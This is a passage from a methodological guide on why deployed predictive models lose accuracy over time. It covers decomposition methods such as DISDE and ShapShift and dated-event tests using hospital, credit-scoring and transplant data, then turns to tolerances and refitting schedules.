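3. If the two sets are the same size, give each old case the weight π and each new case the weight 1 − π. If new cases make up a share α of the total, divide both weights by (1 − α)π + α(1 − π).
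4. Calculate the weighted average loss in each set. These are the losses on the shared mix with the old and new relations.
5. Take the differences between successive losses, as in the table.

A case from either the old or the new data gets a high weight if it looks as though it could have come from the other set. The researchers recommend estimating the uncertainty by resampling the cases and repeating the calculation.

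They tested the method on a model that uses American census data to predict whether a person has a job, and on another that identifies land use from satellite images. The table breaks down each loss of accuracy in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Training data | Test data | Harder familiar cases | Changed relation | Less familiar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | Maryland | 0.8 (0.7) | 6.3 (1.0) | 1.4 (0.7) |
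| Only people aged 25 or under | All ages | 0.2 (0.4) | 0.0 (0.4) | 17.2 (0.3) |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | All ages | 2.0 (0.8) | 0.3 (1.0) | 5.2 (0.6) |
| Images before 2013, standard network | Images from 2016 on | 2.8 (0.2) | 0.0 (0.4) | 4.6 (0.2) |
| Images before 2013, DANN | Images from 2016 on | 0.3 (0.1) | 5.3 (0.4) | 1.5 (0.1) |

The census comparisons involve different populations within a single year, but the researchers knew what had changed in each, so they could check the method's results. In the first comparison, they had left education out of the features, though it affects employment and is higher in Maryland. DISDE correctly attributed most of the loss to a changed relation. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.

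The method also correctly attributed the losses in the two age comparisons to a change in the mix of people. When the training data contained only young people, adding people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were overrepresented, giving more weight to older people in the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

DISDE links such reweighting to the column for harder familiar cases, but that column accounted for only 2.0 points, less than half as much as the column for less familiar cases. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two columns can be somewhat arbitrary, so adding them together is safer for most decisions.

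The satellite images are the only test across time, although the regions in the data also changed. Both networks lost about 7 points of accuracy. DANN trains a network to use features that look alike in old and new images. It largely succeeded, but the loss moved into the column for a changed relation, meaning that old and new images that looked alike to the network now more often had different correct answers.

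DISDE's result therefore depends on the features the developer gives it. The same decline can appear as a change in the mix of cases with one set of features and as a changed relation between features and outcome with another. If an important feature is missing, as education was, a change in its distribution appears as a changed relation.

Opposite changes can also cancel out in the average. If the model's error rises by 5 points for half the shared cases and falls by 5 points for the other half, the term for a changed relation is 0, although the relation may have changed for every case.

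DISDE needs the two windows to overlap, meaning that similar cases must appear in both. When the training data contained nobody over 25, there were no earlier error rates for people above that age. DISDE therefore attributed all their added error to less familiar cases, and no calculation could have shown whether the relation between features and outcome also differed for them. If a hospital's new software leaves a field blank for every patient, that field alone identifies the new cases, and the windows no longer overlap at all.

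The student data from Siberia may have this problem. Kustitskaya and colleagues trained a random forest to identify the year of each record from the course platform, and its precision and recall were both above 97%. A classifier this accurate leaves almost no shared cases to compare, though its scores may be higher because records of the same students were in both the training and test sets. A developer can leave out features that identify the period, such as dates, or base the comparison on a few features of interest. The result then describes changes in those features only.

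DISDE also works only for measures that average a loss over individual cases, such as accuracy or the Brier score. It cannot divide a fall in F1 or AUROC, because F1 depends on all the cases together and AUROC compares pairs of cases. It compares two windows at a time, so a developer with more than two has to choose which windows to pair.

### Explaining changed predictions with ShapShift

*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation to explain why a model's average prediction has changed. The method does not use outcomes, so it cannot explain a change in error. It is useful when the predictions themselves have consequences, for example if a bank's model suddenly approves more loans.

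ShapShift uses the structure of a decision tree. Each split sends a share of the cases one way and the rest the other. The predictions at the ends of the branches are fixed, so the average prediction can change only if these shares change. ShapShift switches the shares from their old values to their new ones in every possible order, then averages each share's effect across those orders.

Suppose a decision tree first splits patients by whether they came by ambulance, then splits the ambulance patients by whether they are over 75. It predicts a 70% chance of admission for older ambulance patients, 40% for younger ones and 20% for everyone else.

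| | Old window | New window | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who came by ambulance | 30% | 40% | +3.5 points |
| Share of ambulance patients over 75 | 40% | 60% | +2.1 points |
| Average prediction | 29.6% | 35.2% | +5.6 points |

The hospital learns that it should expect more admissions, mainly because more patients are coming by ambulance. ShapShift gives this explanation whether or not the actual admission rate also rises. If the actual rate rises by 5.6 points too, the average prediction is as accurate as before, but if it stays at 29.6%, the model now overestimates admissions.

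No single tree determines a random forest's predictions, so Bewley and colleagues apply the method to each tree and add an "unexplained" term. This term covers changes in the forest's average prediction within the tree's branches. They choose the tree with the smallest unexplained term. For other models, such as neural networks, they train a separate tree to make this term small.

In a test on breast cancer records, a forest model's average predicted chance of malignancy was 25.3 percentage points lower for cases reported after January 1989 than for those reported that month. Depending on the tree, between 0.4% and 31.2% of the change was unexplained. The best tree attributed most of the change to a larger share of tumours with low scores for normal nucleoli, which are structures in the cell nucleus.

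The unexplained term can be small even when the explanation is incomplete, because a rise in the forest's predictions in one branch can cancel out a fall in another. Choosing the best of 100 trees makes this cancellation more likely. The developer can check the explanation by comparing the forest's average prediction in each branch between the two windows, and by seeing whether other trees with small unexplained terms indicate the same cause.

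## What changes in policy, practice, population and record-keeping reveal

Loss attribution and DISDE can trace added error to certain features or cases but, as with the atrial fibrillation feature, not to the real-world events behind it. Often the developer already suspects an event, such as new software or a new rule, and knows when it took effect. The developer can then test the suspicion by comparing records from before and after that date.

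### Turning a date into a test

The test is more convincing if the developer writes down the expected effects before looking at the results. Here are three possible events at a hospital with a fixed admission model:

| Event | Expected change in features | Expected change in errors | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| New software leaves the means of arrival blank | The field empties on the first day, and its SHAP values change | More missed admissions among ambulance patients | Predictions for patients whose field staff still fill in |
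| The short-stay ward closes | None | More false alarms among patients who would have had a short stay | Errors for patients who need a long stay |
| A retirement village opens nearby | More patients over 75 | Total error changes with the mix of ages | The error rate at each age |

The explanations imply different results, so the findings can support one over another. If false alarms rise while the features and SHAP values stay the same, the results are consistent with the ward closure but not with the software fault.

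A control is a site, group or feature that the event should not have affected. Suppose one hospital installs the new software and a neighbour keeps the old one. The table gives the share of admissions that the same model misses at each:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with new software | 25% | 37% | +12 points |
| Hospital with old software | 24% | 27% | +3 points |

The estimated effect of the software is the difference between the two changes:

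effect = (37 − 25) − (27 − 24) = 9 points

This calculation, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that both hospitals would have changed by the same amount without the new software. The developer can check whether the hospitals' rates moved together in earlier windows, and can also repeat the calculation at dates when nothing happened. If the gap between the hospitals moved by 9 points or more at 4 of 20 ordinary month boundaries, the apparent effect could easily be normal variation.

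When an event reaches everyone eventually, those it reaches later can serve as controls for those it reaches first. Guttman-Kenney (2025), in *Credit Reporting Relief from Natural Disasters*, used this design to study "disaster flags", which American lenders can add to a customer's credit report after a hurricane or flood. He compared borrowers who lived through the same disaster and had similar records beforehand, but whose flags appeared a month apart. Comparing borrowers only before and after their flags would have mixed the effect of the flag with that of the disaster. The flags are meant to protect people's access to credit, yet borrowers opened fewer new accounts after receiving one, perhaps because some lenders took the flag as a bad sign.

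### Why matching dates do not prove cause

A developer who searches for an explanation after a fall in accuracy will usually find one. If an organisation makes notable changes at random times, once a month on average, about 63% of months will contain at least one change. Several events may also share a date. Guttman-Kenney avoids drawing conclusions from the pandemic because so many policies began at once.

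The date on an American credit score from 2020 can be misleading, because the score may reflect the borrower's earlier payment status. Credit scores are the output of predictive models. The Equifax Risk Score, for example, predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. In March 2020, the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law, changed one of the main inputs to such scores. As FinRegLab's *Disaster Related Credit Reporting Options* (2020) explains, lenders that agreed to pause a customer's payments had to keep reporting the account's earlier status. Someone who had stopped paying could therefore still appear to be up to date.

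Average household credit scores had been flat at about 712, but they rose seven points between March and September 2020, even though unemployment had reached 14.8%. An analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York warned that scores "may be less informative", according to Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021). The obvious explanation was that the new rule had raised scores by hiding missed payments.

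Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021) found in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak* that the rule was not the main reason average credit scores rose. If it had been, scores should have risen mainly among households that had paused their payments, but their scores moved much like those of households that kept paying. The rule did protect the households that paused from a fall in their scores, but there were too few of them to raise the national average by much.

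Credit scores rose mainly because people were using less of their credit card limits, probably because they had fewer ways to spend money and were receiving government payments. A 10-percentage-point fall in the share of the limit used was associated with a rise of about 9 points in the score. Lower card use accounted for about 30% of the increase among the tenth of households with the lowest scores, and for 40–45% among the rest.

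That leaves more than half of the rise unexplained, and the researchers say they cannot isolate the exact effect of each cause. They also did not measure whether scores became worse at predicting missed payments. To test the New York warning, a researcher would need to follow borrowers for the next two years and compare the score's accuracy among those who had paused their payments with its accuracy among similar borrowers who had not.

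### A new records system in intensive care

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced CareVue, the software that stored its intensive care records, with MetaVision. Every measurement received a new code. Heart rate, for instance, changed from item 211 to item 220045.

Many researchers develop models on MIMIC-III, a database of the hospital's records. Most had tested their models on random splits because the public version disguises the dates. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained the true year of each admission under a special agreement. They selected 21,877 patients who had spent at least 36 hours in intensive care. Their models used data from the first 24 hours to predict whether a patient would die in the unit and whether the stay would exceed three days.

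The inputs were basic demographic facts and 181 hourly laboratory results and vital signs. More than 90% of the hourly values were missing, because staff take most measurements only occasionally. The researchers carried the last known value forward and added two further inputs for each measurement: whether staff had taken it in that hour, and how long ago they had last taken it. They then compared four ways of representing the data:

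- **Raw codes:** each of the 181 codes is a separate feature, so a model has no way of knowing that items 211 and 220045 are both heart rate.
- **Principal components:** a statistical procedure compresses the raw inputs for each hour into 68 combinations that preserve as much of their variation as possible.
- **Automatic grouping:** software matches the written description of each code to a standard medical vocabulary and merges codes that share a concept.
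- **Clinical grouping:** experts sort the codes into 68 groups, convert them to common units and average them. One group contains both heart rate codes, and another contains three ways of measuring blood sugar.

The researchers also used three training regimes and tested each on every year from 2003 to 2012. In the first, they trained a model on data from 2001–2002 and never updated it. In the second, they trained a new model every year on the previous year alone, and in the third, on all earlier years. They used logistic regression, a random forest and two recurrent networks, which read the measurements hour by hour. One of the networks, GRU-D, is designed for data with many gaps.

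The table shows how well the models predicted death when the researchers retrained them every year on all earlier data. The largest fall is the AUROC in 2003 minus the lowest AUROC in any later year.

| Model | Average AUROC, raw codes | Average AUROC, clinical grouping | Largest fall, raw codes | Largest fall, clinical grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
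| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM network | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D network | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With raw codes, performance dropped rapidly in 2008. For long stays, the random forest's largest fall was 0.10 with raw codes and 0.03 with the clinical grouping.

Annual retraining did not prevent the drop. The training data for models tested on 2008 contained none of the new codes, and for some years afterwards most of the training data still used the old ones. GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new records, but the other models did not recover quickly. Principal components did worse than the raw codes. Automatic grouping helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the random forest or the LSTM.

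The clinical grouping serves as a control because it covers the same patients, outcomes and years as the raw codes. If the patients had become harder to predict, scores should have fallen with both versions. The random forest's score fell by 0.23 more with raw codes than with grouped ones, which suggests how much of the loss came from the coding. This is only a rough estimate, since the worst year may differ between versions. Grouping also reduces the number of features and the share of missing values, which could make a model steadier even without a change of software. The scores with raw codes already varied considerably before 2008.

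With raw codes, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 on a random split, compared with a yearly average of 0.76 when tested in time order. With clinical grouping, the figures were 0.86 and 0.85, so the random split inflated the AUROC more for raw codes. However, experts must create the clinical groups by hand, and another hospital's system would need its own.

### Fields that come and go

American cancer registries added fields and later dropped them, which allows a more specific test of how record-keeping affects models. Using lung cancer data, Zhou and colleagues plotted the AUROC of logistic regressions alongside the models' coefficients and the share of patients with each field filled in. The AUROC of newly trained models jumped in 1983, when the registries introduced a set of codes for how far a tumour had spread. It jumped again in 1988, when a different set replaced the first, and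 fell around 2003, when the registries removed the second set.

If the missing fields caused the fall in 2003, models that had learned to predict without them should have coped better, and they did. The performance of models trained on only the previous four years dropped sharply if all their training data came from after 1988. Models trained on the full history, which included patients without the later codes, avoided the drop on the same patients.

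### Diagnosis codes and sepsis

A second change of codes at the Boston hospital affected models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) studied about 50,000 intensive care patients from 2008 to 2019 to learn how well products sold by Epic and Dascena would perform over time. The products are not public, so the team built its own models from the features the companies had published. Dascena's list consists of age and six vital signs. Epic's has more than 40 features, including laboratory results, medication and long-term illnesses.

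The team trained logistic regressions and recurrent networks on data from 2008–2010 and applied them unchanged to later patients. The models used 24 hours of data to predict whether sepsis would begin six hours later. Each AUROC is an average over three training runs.

| Features | Model | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dascena list | Recurrent network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
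| Dascena list | Logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |
| Epic list | Recurrent network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic list | Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic list without diagnosis codes | Recurrent network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic list without diagnosis codes | Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

The recurrent network with Epic's features ended up barely better than chance. The researchers suspected the cause was the hospital's switch in October 2015 from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the standard list of diagnosis codes. Nine features, including diabetes and heart failure, depended on those codes, and a model trained on the old edition could not use the new one.

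Yang and colleagues tested this by removing the nine features and retraining the models. The recurrent network's performance then fell by 0.045 instead of 0.204, which is strong evidence that the codes caused most of its decline. Logistic regression fell by about the same amount with the codes (0.080) as without them (0.082), so the paper's conclusion that the switch was a major cause of degradation in the models with Epic's features is true only of the network.

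A random split would have made the diagnosis codes seem harmless. On patients from all years mixed together, the recurrent network scored 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them.

The timing of the fall is less certain than its cause. The 2014–16 window contains 21 months before the switch and 15 months after it, so it can't show whether the fall began in October 2015. Monthly windows would show this, but the public data give only a three-year range for each patient.

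The diagnosis codes also cannot explain why all six models got worse between 2014–16 and 2017–19, by 0.023 to 0.059. A change in medical practice may have contributed by altering the outcome itself. The study's definition of sepsis requires worsening organ function around a time when doctors have ordered both antibiotics and microbiology samples. In the later years, staff took fewer samples in the first ten hours of a patient's stay, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission. Patients may have been falling ill as early as before, while doctors ordered the samples later.

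Clinicians told the team that the hospital had acquired or partnered with other hospitals, which may have changed its patients and its practices. Testing the same models on an outcome that doesn't depend on samples, such as worsening organ function alone, would help distinguish a change in the patients from a change in the label.

### A new rule for donor hearts

On 18 October 2018, the United States replaced its three priority levels for donor hearts with six. Hospitals then used balloon pumps and other temporary devices more often to support patients waiting for a transplant. A developer could have predicted that features describing these devices would change in frequency and perhaps in importance.

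Liou, Mostofsky and colleagues (2025), in *Survival machine learning methods for mortality prediction after heart transplantation*, compared 7,160 adults who received a heart after the change with an earlier group. For the earlier group, they used transplants from November 2014 onward and ended follow-up in June 2017, so that it covered the same seasons as the later group and stopped before doctors could start adapting to the coming rule.

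The researchers trained eight types of model in each period to predict survival for one year after the transplant. They tested each on a random 10% of patients from its own period, and also tested the earlier models on the later patients. Their measure was the C-index, a version of the AUROC for how long patients survive. These are averages over the eight types, with the two strongest types on later patients shown separately:

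| | Earlier model, earlier patients | Earlier model, later patients | Later model, later patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight types | 0.638 | 0.606 | 0.608 |
| Random survival forest | 0.656 | 0.616 | 0.628 |
| Boosted Cox regression | 0.654 | 0.633 | 0.627 |

On average, the earlier models scored 0.032 lower on later patients, and new models recovered only 0.002 of that drop. For four of the eight types, the earlier model did better than the new one. According to the drift matrix, this means the earlier models had not gone out of date. If the drop was real, it came from patients whose survival was harder to predict with these features. The scores therefore give little support to the paper's recommendation to keep updating such models.

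The loss may be due to chance. The later test set had about 716 patients, of whom perhaps 50 died, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04. The later period also includes more than a year of the pandemic, which could have affected survival regardless of the allocation rule. Children have different allocation rules, so they could serve as an imperfect control for such effects.

The results for feature importance are also mixed. ECMO, a machine that temporarily takes over the work of the heart and lungs, was among the most important features in the earlier random survival forest but not in the later one, which matches the prediction about devices. However, it remained one of the five features selected most often in three other types of model in the later period. HIV status also lost importance, although the new rule gave no obvious reason to expect this, and only 37 of the later patients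 were HIV-positive. Unpredicted changes like this suggest how much importance can vary by chance.

### Simulating a rule before it takes effect

A developer who knows how a rule will alter the records can test a model on similarly altered data before the rule takes effect. US campaigners and legislators have proposed hiding missed payments from the credit reports of people affected by natural disasters. Guttman-Kenney applied versions of this policy to existing records and measured how well credit models could still predict new missed payments.

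The policies hid between 2% and 33% of all missed payments, depending mainly on whether they covered three, six or twelve months after a disaster. The policies lowered the AUROC by only 0.1% to 0.5%. Even hiding every missed payment, whether or not there had been a disaster, lowered it by just 1.0%, because the rest of a credit report contains much of the same information.

The simulation assumes that people would borrow and repay as they did before. It also compares models built with and without the hidden payments. A fixed model that suddenly receives altered inputs could lose far more performance, as the sepsis network did. The developer can measure that risk by altering the same fields in old test data and running the existing model on the altered data.

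### Nineteen years of kidney patients in Brazil

*Beyond Single-Objective Accuracy*, by Campos, Rocha and colleagues, analyses two decades of Brazilian registry data, in which the two most disruptive changes were administrative rather than changes in the population. The paper is student work from the Federal University of Minas Gerais and does not appear to have been published outside the university's collection. *Da Avaliação Estática à Auditoria Contínua*, a published book chapter by two of the paper's co-authors, Gonçalves and Rocha, makes a broader case for continuous auditing of clinical models.

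The registry contains 9.6 million records of 67,267 patients from 1997 to 2015. The models predicted whether a patient would die in a given calendar year, using counts of 500 kinds of event, such as dialysis sessions and prescriptions. For each test year from 2007, the researchers retrained tree ensembles on the preceding years. They compared these with TabPFN and TabICL, two networks that were pretrained on other tables and take the training records as part of their input.

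In 2012, a change in public billing altered how often staff recorded certain medicines, while the death rate stayed fairly stable. The paper describes a sudden decline in every model's performance that year, but its PR-AUC figures do not show one. XGBoost scored 0.208 in 2012 and 0.198 in stable years, and three of the other four models in that comparison also scored slightly higher in 2012.

In 2015, the records were cut short, and recorded deaths fell from about 10% of patients to 4.2%. XGBoost's PR-AUC dropped to 0.138, 30% below its level in stable years. A random model's PR-AUC equals the recorded death rate, so it would have dropped by 58%. The drop in XGBoost's PR-AUC is therefore not evidence that the model had become worse at ranking patients.

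When administrators cut everyone's records short, they may also have made survivors' records resemble those of patients who had died. The event counts and the deaths appear to come from the same calendar year. If so, a patient who dies in March will have fewer recorded dialysis sessions than one who survives until December, and a model can learn to associate short records with death for reasons that have little to do with illness.

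The researchers' own explanation was that the models depended too heavily on medication records. SHAP values supported this for TabICL, which gave high importance to iron and to sevelamer, a drug for kidney patients. The team then tested the idea by setting all 11 medication features to zero for patients in 2015:

| Model | F1 with medication records | F1 without them |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.149 | 0.181 |
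| LightGBM | 0.116 | 0.150 |
| Random forest | 0.076 | 0.100 |
| TabPFN | 0.141 | 0.201 |
| TabICL | 0.166 | 0.186 |

All five models improved without the medication records, which is better evidence that the records had become misleading than SHAP values alone. But the test lacks a control year. If the records became misleading only in 2015, removing them in a stable year such as 2009 should make the models worse. If removing them improved the models in that year too, the change in 2015 would not explain the improvement.

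The gains are also small compared with an inconsistency in the paper. TabICL's F1 for 2015 is 0.166 in this test but 0.109 in the main results, although both seem to use the same training window. The difference of 0.057 is nearly three times TabICL's gain from removing the medication records.

### Changes in who the patients are

Population changes are harder to test because they rarely start on a known date. One example is the MELD score, which uses three blood tests to predict whether someone with liver disease will die within 90 days. The review *Liver Transplantation as a Cornerstone Treatment for Acute-On-Chronic Liver Failure* cites an analysis of 120,156 Americans listed for a transplant, in which the score's AUROC fell from 0.80 in 2002 to 0.71 in 2016.

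The review suggests that the score became less accurate mainly because the causes of liver disease had changed and doctors were listing very ill patients sooner. If so, the score should have remained about as accurate as before among patients with the same cause of disease and a similar condition when listed. If its accuracy declined within those groups too, something else was involved.

The effects of sudden population changes can be just as hard to isolate. Ji and colleagues mention that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert after it began raising false alarms in April 2020. They attribute the false alarms to a change in patient demographics during the pandemic, but hospital practice was changing in the same weeks, as in Southampton.

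Comparing similar groups can at least remove the effect of a known difference. In national COVID-19 data, the ages of infected people shifted throughout the pandemic. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work that found this shift distorted estimates of how much the death rate had improved. Comparing death rates at each age avoids this error.

### When people act on the predictions

A model can also change the outcomes that developers later use to test it. The MELD score helps decide who receives a donated liver first. *Prognostic Abilities and Quality Assessment of Models* reports that deaths on the waiting list in Germany fell from about 20% to 10% after the country added the score to its allocation rules. Other improvements in care may have contributed. If patients with high scores receive transplants sooner, fewer of them will die waiting, and the score will seem to have overestimated their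 risk.

In an invented example, a model correctly predicts a 40% risk of death for 200 of 1,000 patients and a 5% risk for the other 800. The hospital then starts giving the high-risk patients a treatment that halves their risk.

| | Before staff use the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 200 high-risk patients | 80 | 40 |
| Deaths among 800 low-risk patients | 40 | 40 |
| Precision of the high-risk flag | 40% | 20% |
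| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The model helped save 40 lives, yet its precision has halved and its AUROC has fallen by about 10 points. If the treatment had reduced the high-risk patients' risk to 5%, the AUROC would be 0.5, making the model look useless.

Refitting could make matters worse. A new model trained on the later records would predict a 20% risk for the high-risk patients. If the hospital used that model to decide who gets treatment, and treated only patients above 30%, it would stop treating these patients. Their risk would return to 40%, and the model's predictions for them would no longer be accurate.

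Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. The definition of sepsis in *AI Gone Astray* requires doctors to have ordered samples and antibiotics. An alert that prompts doctors to order both would help create the outcome it predicted, even for some patients whose organs were failing for another reason. In lending, outcomes are missing because a bank that rejects applicants with low scores never learns whether they would have repaid. Later tests therefore cover only the applicants it accepted.

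The day staff begin to use a model is another dated event, and the pattern of deaths after it can help explain a fall in AUROC. If feedback explains the fall, deaths should decrease among flagged patients and stay the same among the rest, as in the table. If the model has instead become worse at identifying who is at risk, more of the deaths should occur among patients it did not flag.

A hospital can prepare for this test by introducing the model in some wards before others, in random order. The wards still waiting can calculate the scores without showing them to staff, which lets the hospital measure how accurate the model is when nobody acts on it. Once every ward uses the model, the hospital has no waiting wards left for comparison, so it should also record which predictions staff saw and what treatment followed. Testing the model only on untreated patients is not a safe substitute, because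 doctors may have had good reasons for not treating them, such as an illness too advanced for the treatment to help.

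## Judging whether a model will hold up

Tests on past windows show how a model has behaved. An organisation must then decide whether to keep the model for the next window, correct it, replace it or stop using it. Before running the tests, the developer should write down which results would justify each choice, because a disappointing score is easy to excuse afterwards.

### Setting tolerances

A tolerance is the worst result the organisation will accept on a measure, and it should be based on the consequences of errors. For example, a hospital that keeps six beds in reserve might accept forecasts of daily admissions that are off by up to six on average.

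A tolerance also has to leave room for errors that no model can avoid. Even if every predicted probability p is correct, the number of admissions varies by chance. If patients' outcomes are independent, the standard deviation for one day is

√[Σ p(1 − p)], summed over that day's patients

For a calibrated model, the Brier score estimates the average of p(1 − p), the variance of each patient's outcome. The Perth admission model scored about 208 patients a day, and the best Brier score that Williams and colleagues achieved was 0.105. The standard deviation of the daily forecast error would therefore be √(208 × 0.105) = 4.7 beds. The forecast would miss by an average of 3.7 beds a day, so a tolerance of two beds would reject even a perfectly calibrated model.

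The average window, the worst window and the trend each need a tolerance. In this invented example, two models have the same average bed error over six half-years:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average | Worst | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4.5 | 7 | +1.0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 9 | −0.2 |

Model A has just crossed the limit of six beds and will probably get worse. Model B crossed it once and recovered, so the hospital should find out what happened in that half-year and whether it could happen again.

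The worst of many windows will look bad partly by chance. Among 24 quarters, the lowest AUROC will typically be about two standard errors below the average even if nothing has changed. A sensible rule is to pass a model if the whole confidence interval is within the tolerance, fail it if the whole interval is outside, and otherwise collect more data.

A window can also be hard for every model, so a fixed model that fails in it is not necessarily out of date. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, studied 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital. Even a model they refitted every week was off by 5.0 beds a day in the third quarter of 2021, twice its usual error. Daily attendance varied more in that quarter than in any other.

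### The gap to a refitted model

Comparing the fixed model with a refitted one on the same cases separates ageing from difficulty. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, express the gap as a share of the newer model's advantage over chance:

ageing = (AUROC of new model − AUROC of old model) / (AUROC of new model − 0.5)

If a new model scores 0.80 and an old one 0.77, the old model has lost 0.03/0.30, or 10%, of the new model's advantage over a baseline of 0.50. This loss is averaged over all pairs in a drift matrix with the same difference in age.

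The title of the first Perth study promises a simulation of covariate and concept drift, but Williams and colleagues replayed real visits and added no artificial drift. Alongside the fixed model, they ran two copies, refitting one every quarter and the other every half-year on all the data so far. These are averages for 2018–2023:

| | Fixed | Refitted half-yearly | Refitted quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
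| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Bed error | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Sensitivity | 65.6% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| Specificity | 90.8% | 95.4% | 95.1% |

The fixed model's AUROC alone did not show that the model was becoming outdated, but comparing it with the refitted copies showed that a newer model could do better. The performance gap was small in 2018 and widened most after the third quarter of 2020.

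The bed error in this study shows whether forecasts were too high or too low overall, not how far off they were on a typical day. It was only 0.04 in the training period, even though chance alone would make a forecast miss by about four beds a day, so overestimates and underestimates must have cancelled out within each quarter.

Quarterly refitting had no detectable benefit over half-yearly refitting. Both copies of the model had the same training data at the start of the first and third quarters of each year, so only the second and fourth quarters could show an advantage. After accounting for this, the researchers estimated a difference of −0.12 beds (95% interval −0.71 to 0.46). The half-yearly copy had a lower average error, but the gap must have been about as large in quarters when both copies had the same training data, so it was probably noise from refitting.

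Bed error rose over the six years, even for the refitted copies of the model. Williams and colleagues suggest that the growing number of old records obscured recent changes.

They also tracked each feature with the population stability index (PSI), a common measure of covariate shift:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q/p), summed over the categories or ranges of the feature

Here p and q are the shares of old and new cases in each category. If arrivals by ambulance rise from 30% to 40%, the PSI is 0.1 × ln(0.4/0.3) − 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.7) = 0.04. By convention, values from 0.1 to 0.25 indicate moderate change and higher values substantial change. The PSI for presenting complaint exceeded 0.25 in all but one quarter, including most of 2018, when the fixed and refitted models performed about equally well. An alarm set at 0.25 would have gone off in almost every quarter, so it is a poor substitute for a tolerance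 on errors.

### How often to refit

The children's hospital study compared nine schedules with a fixed model over five years. Its bed error is the average size of the daily misses, so overestimates and underestimates do not cancel out.

| Refitted | AUROC | Bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.7 |
| Every 3 months | 0.842 | 3.7 |
| Every 6 months | 0.840 | 3.5 |
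| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.1 |
| Every 2 years | 0.831 | 3.9 |
| Every 3 years | 0.843 | 5.9 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.7 |

Refitting every three years gave as good an AUROC as refitting every week, but more than twice the bed error. Williams and colleagues recommend refitting at least monthly. They call the monthly schedule "non-inferior" to the weekly one because the difference was not significant (p = 0.34). That test is too weak, because even the difference between a good schedule and a bad one could fail to reach significance in a small study. The researchers could instead have chosen an acceptable margin in advance, such as half a bed, and checked that the confidence interval for the difference stayed within it. The monthly schedule would probably have passed, since the average difference was 0.16 beds.

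Error did not rise steadily as the interval between refits grew, possibly because of when the refits fell. The data changed sharply in early 2022. A three-year schedule starting in July 2019 would have refitted the model in July 2022, soon after the change, while a two-year schedule would have refitted it in July 2021. Repeating the simulation with different starting dates would show how much each result depended on timing.

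The absolute errors are also surprisingly small. With 187 visits a day and a Brier score of 0.113, chance alone should produce an error of about 3.7 beds, but the reported error is 2.6. Full wards may have kept admissions steadier than they would be if patients' outcomes were independent, or the calculation may have averaged out some errors. The figures are safer to use for comparing schedules than for predicting a specific level of accuracy.

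Williams and colleagues suggest that future systems could refit whenever the bed error crosses a preset threshold, and at least monthly.

### Whether features have a reason to stay predictive

A feature that measures a patient's condition is more likely to stay predictive than one that reflects staff habits. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the effect of a disease on patients, which may be stable, with a drug-prescribing policy, which can change suddenly. For each important feature, a developer can ask who records it, which rules or software could alter it, and whether it would still predict the outcome if staff behaved differently. For example, a low oxygen level is more likely to remain predictive after such a change than the fact that a nurse measured oxygen at all.

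Removing features that have changed may not stop a model's performance from declining. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that US veterans' hospitals use to predict hospital admission or death within 90 days. Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, precision fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. The researchers found large shifts in 19 features, including office visits, telehealth use and blood tests. When they retrained the model on 2016 data without the features they had linked to drift, precision and the other measures declined just as much.

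Most of this result is explained by the lower outcome rate, which removing features cannot change. The share of veterans who were admitted or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. If the score had kept its original sensitivity (48.4%) and false positive rate (8.5%), precision would still have dropped to about 14.9%.

### From results to a response

The table sets out common patterns of results. The readings are starting points, because different changes can produce the same pattern.

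| Result | Likely reading | Response |
|---|---|---|
| All measures within tolerance, refitted model no better | No important change | Keep |
| AUROC steady, calibration intercept moved, slope near 1 | Level drift | Recalibrate the intercept |
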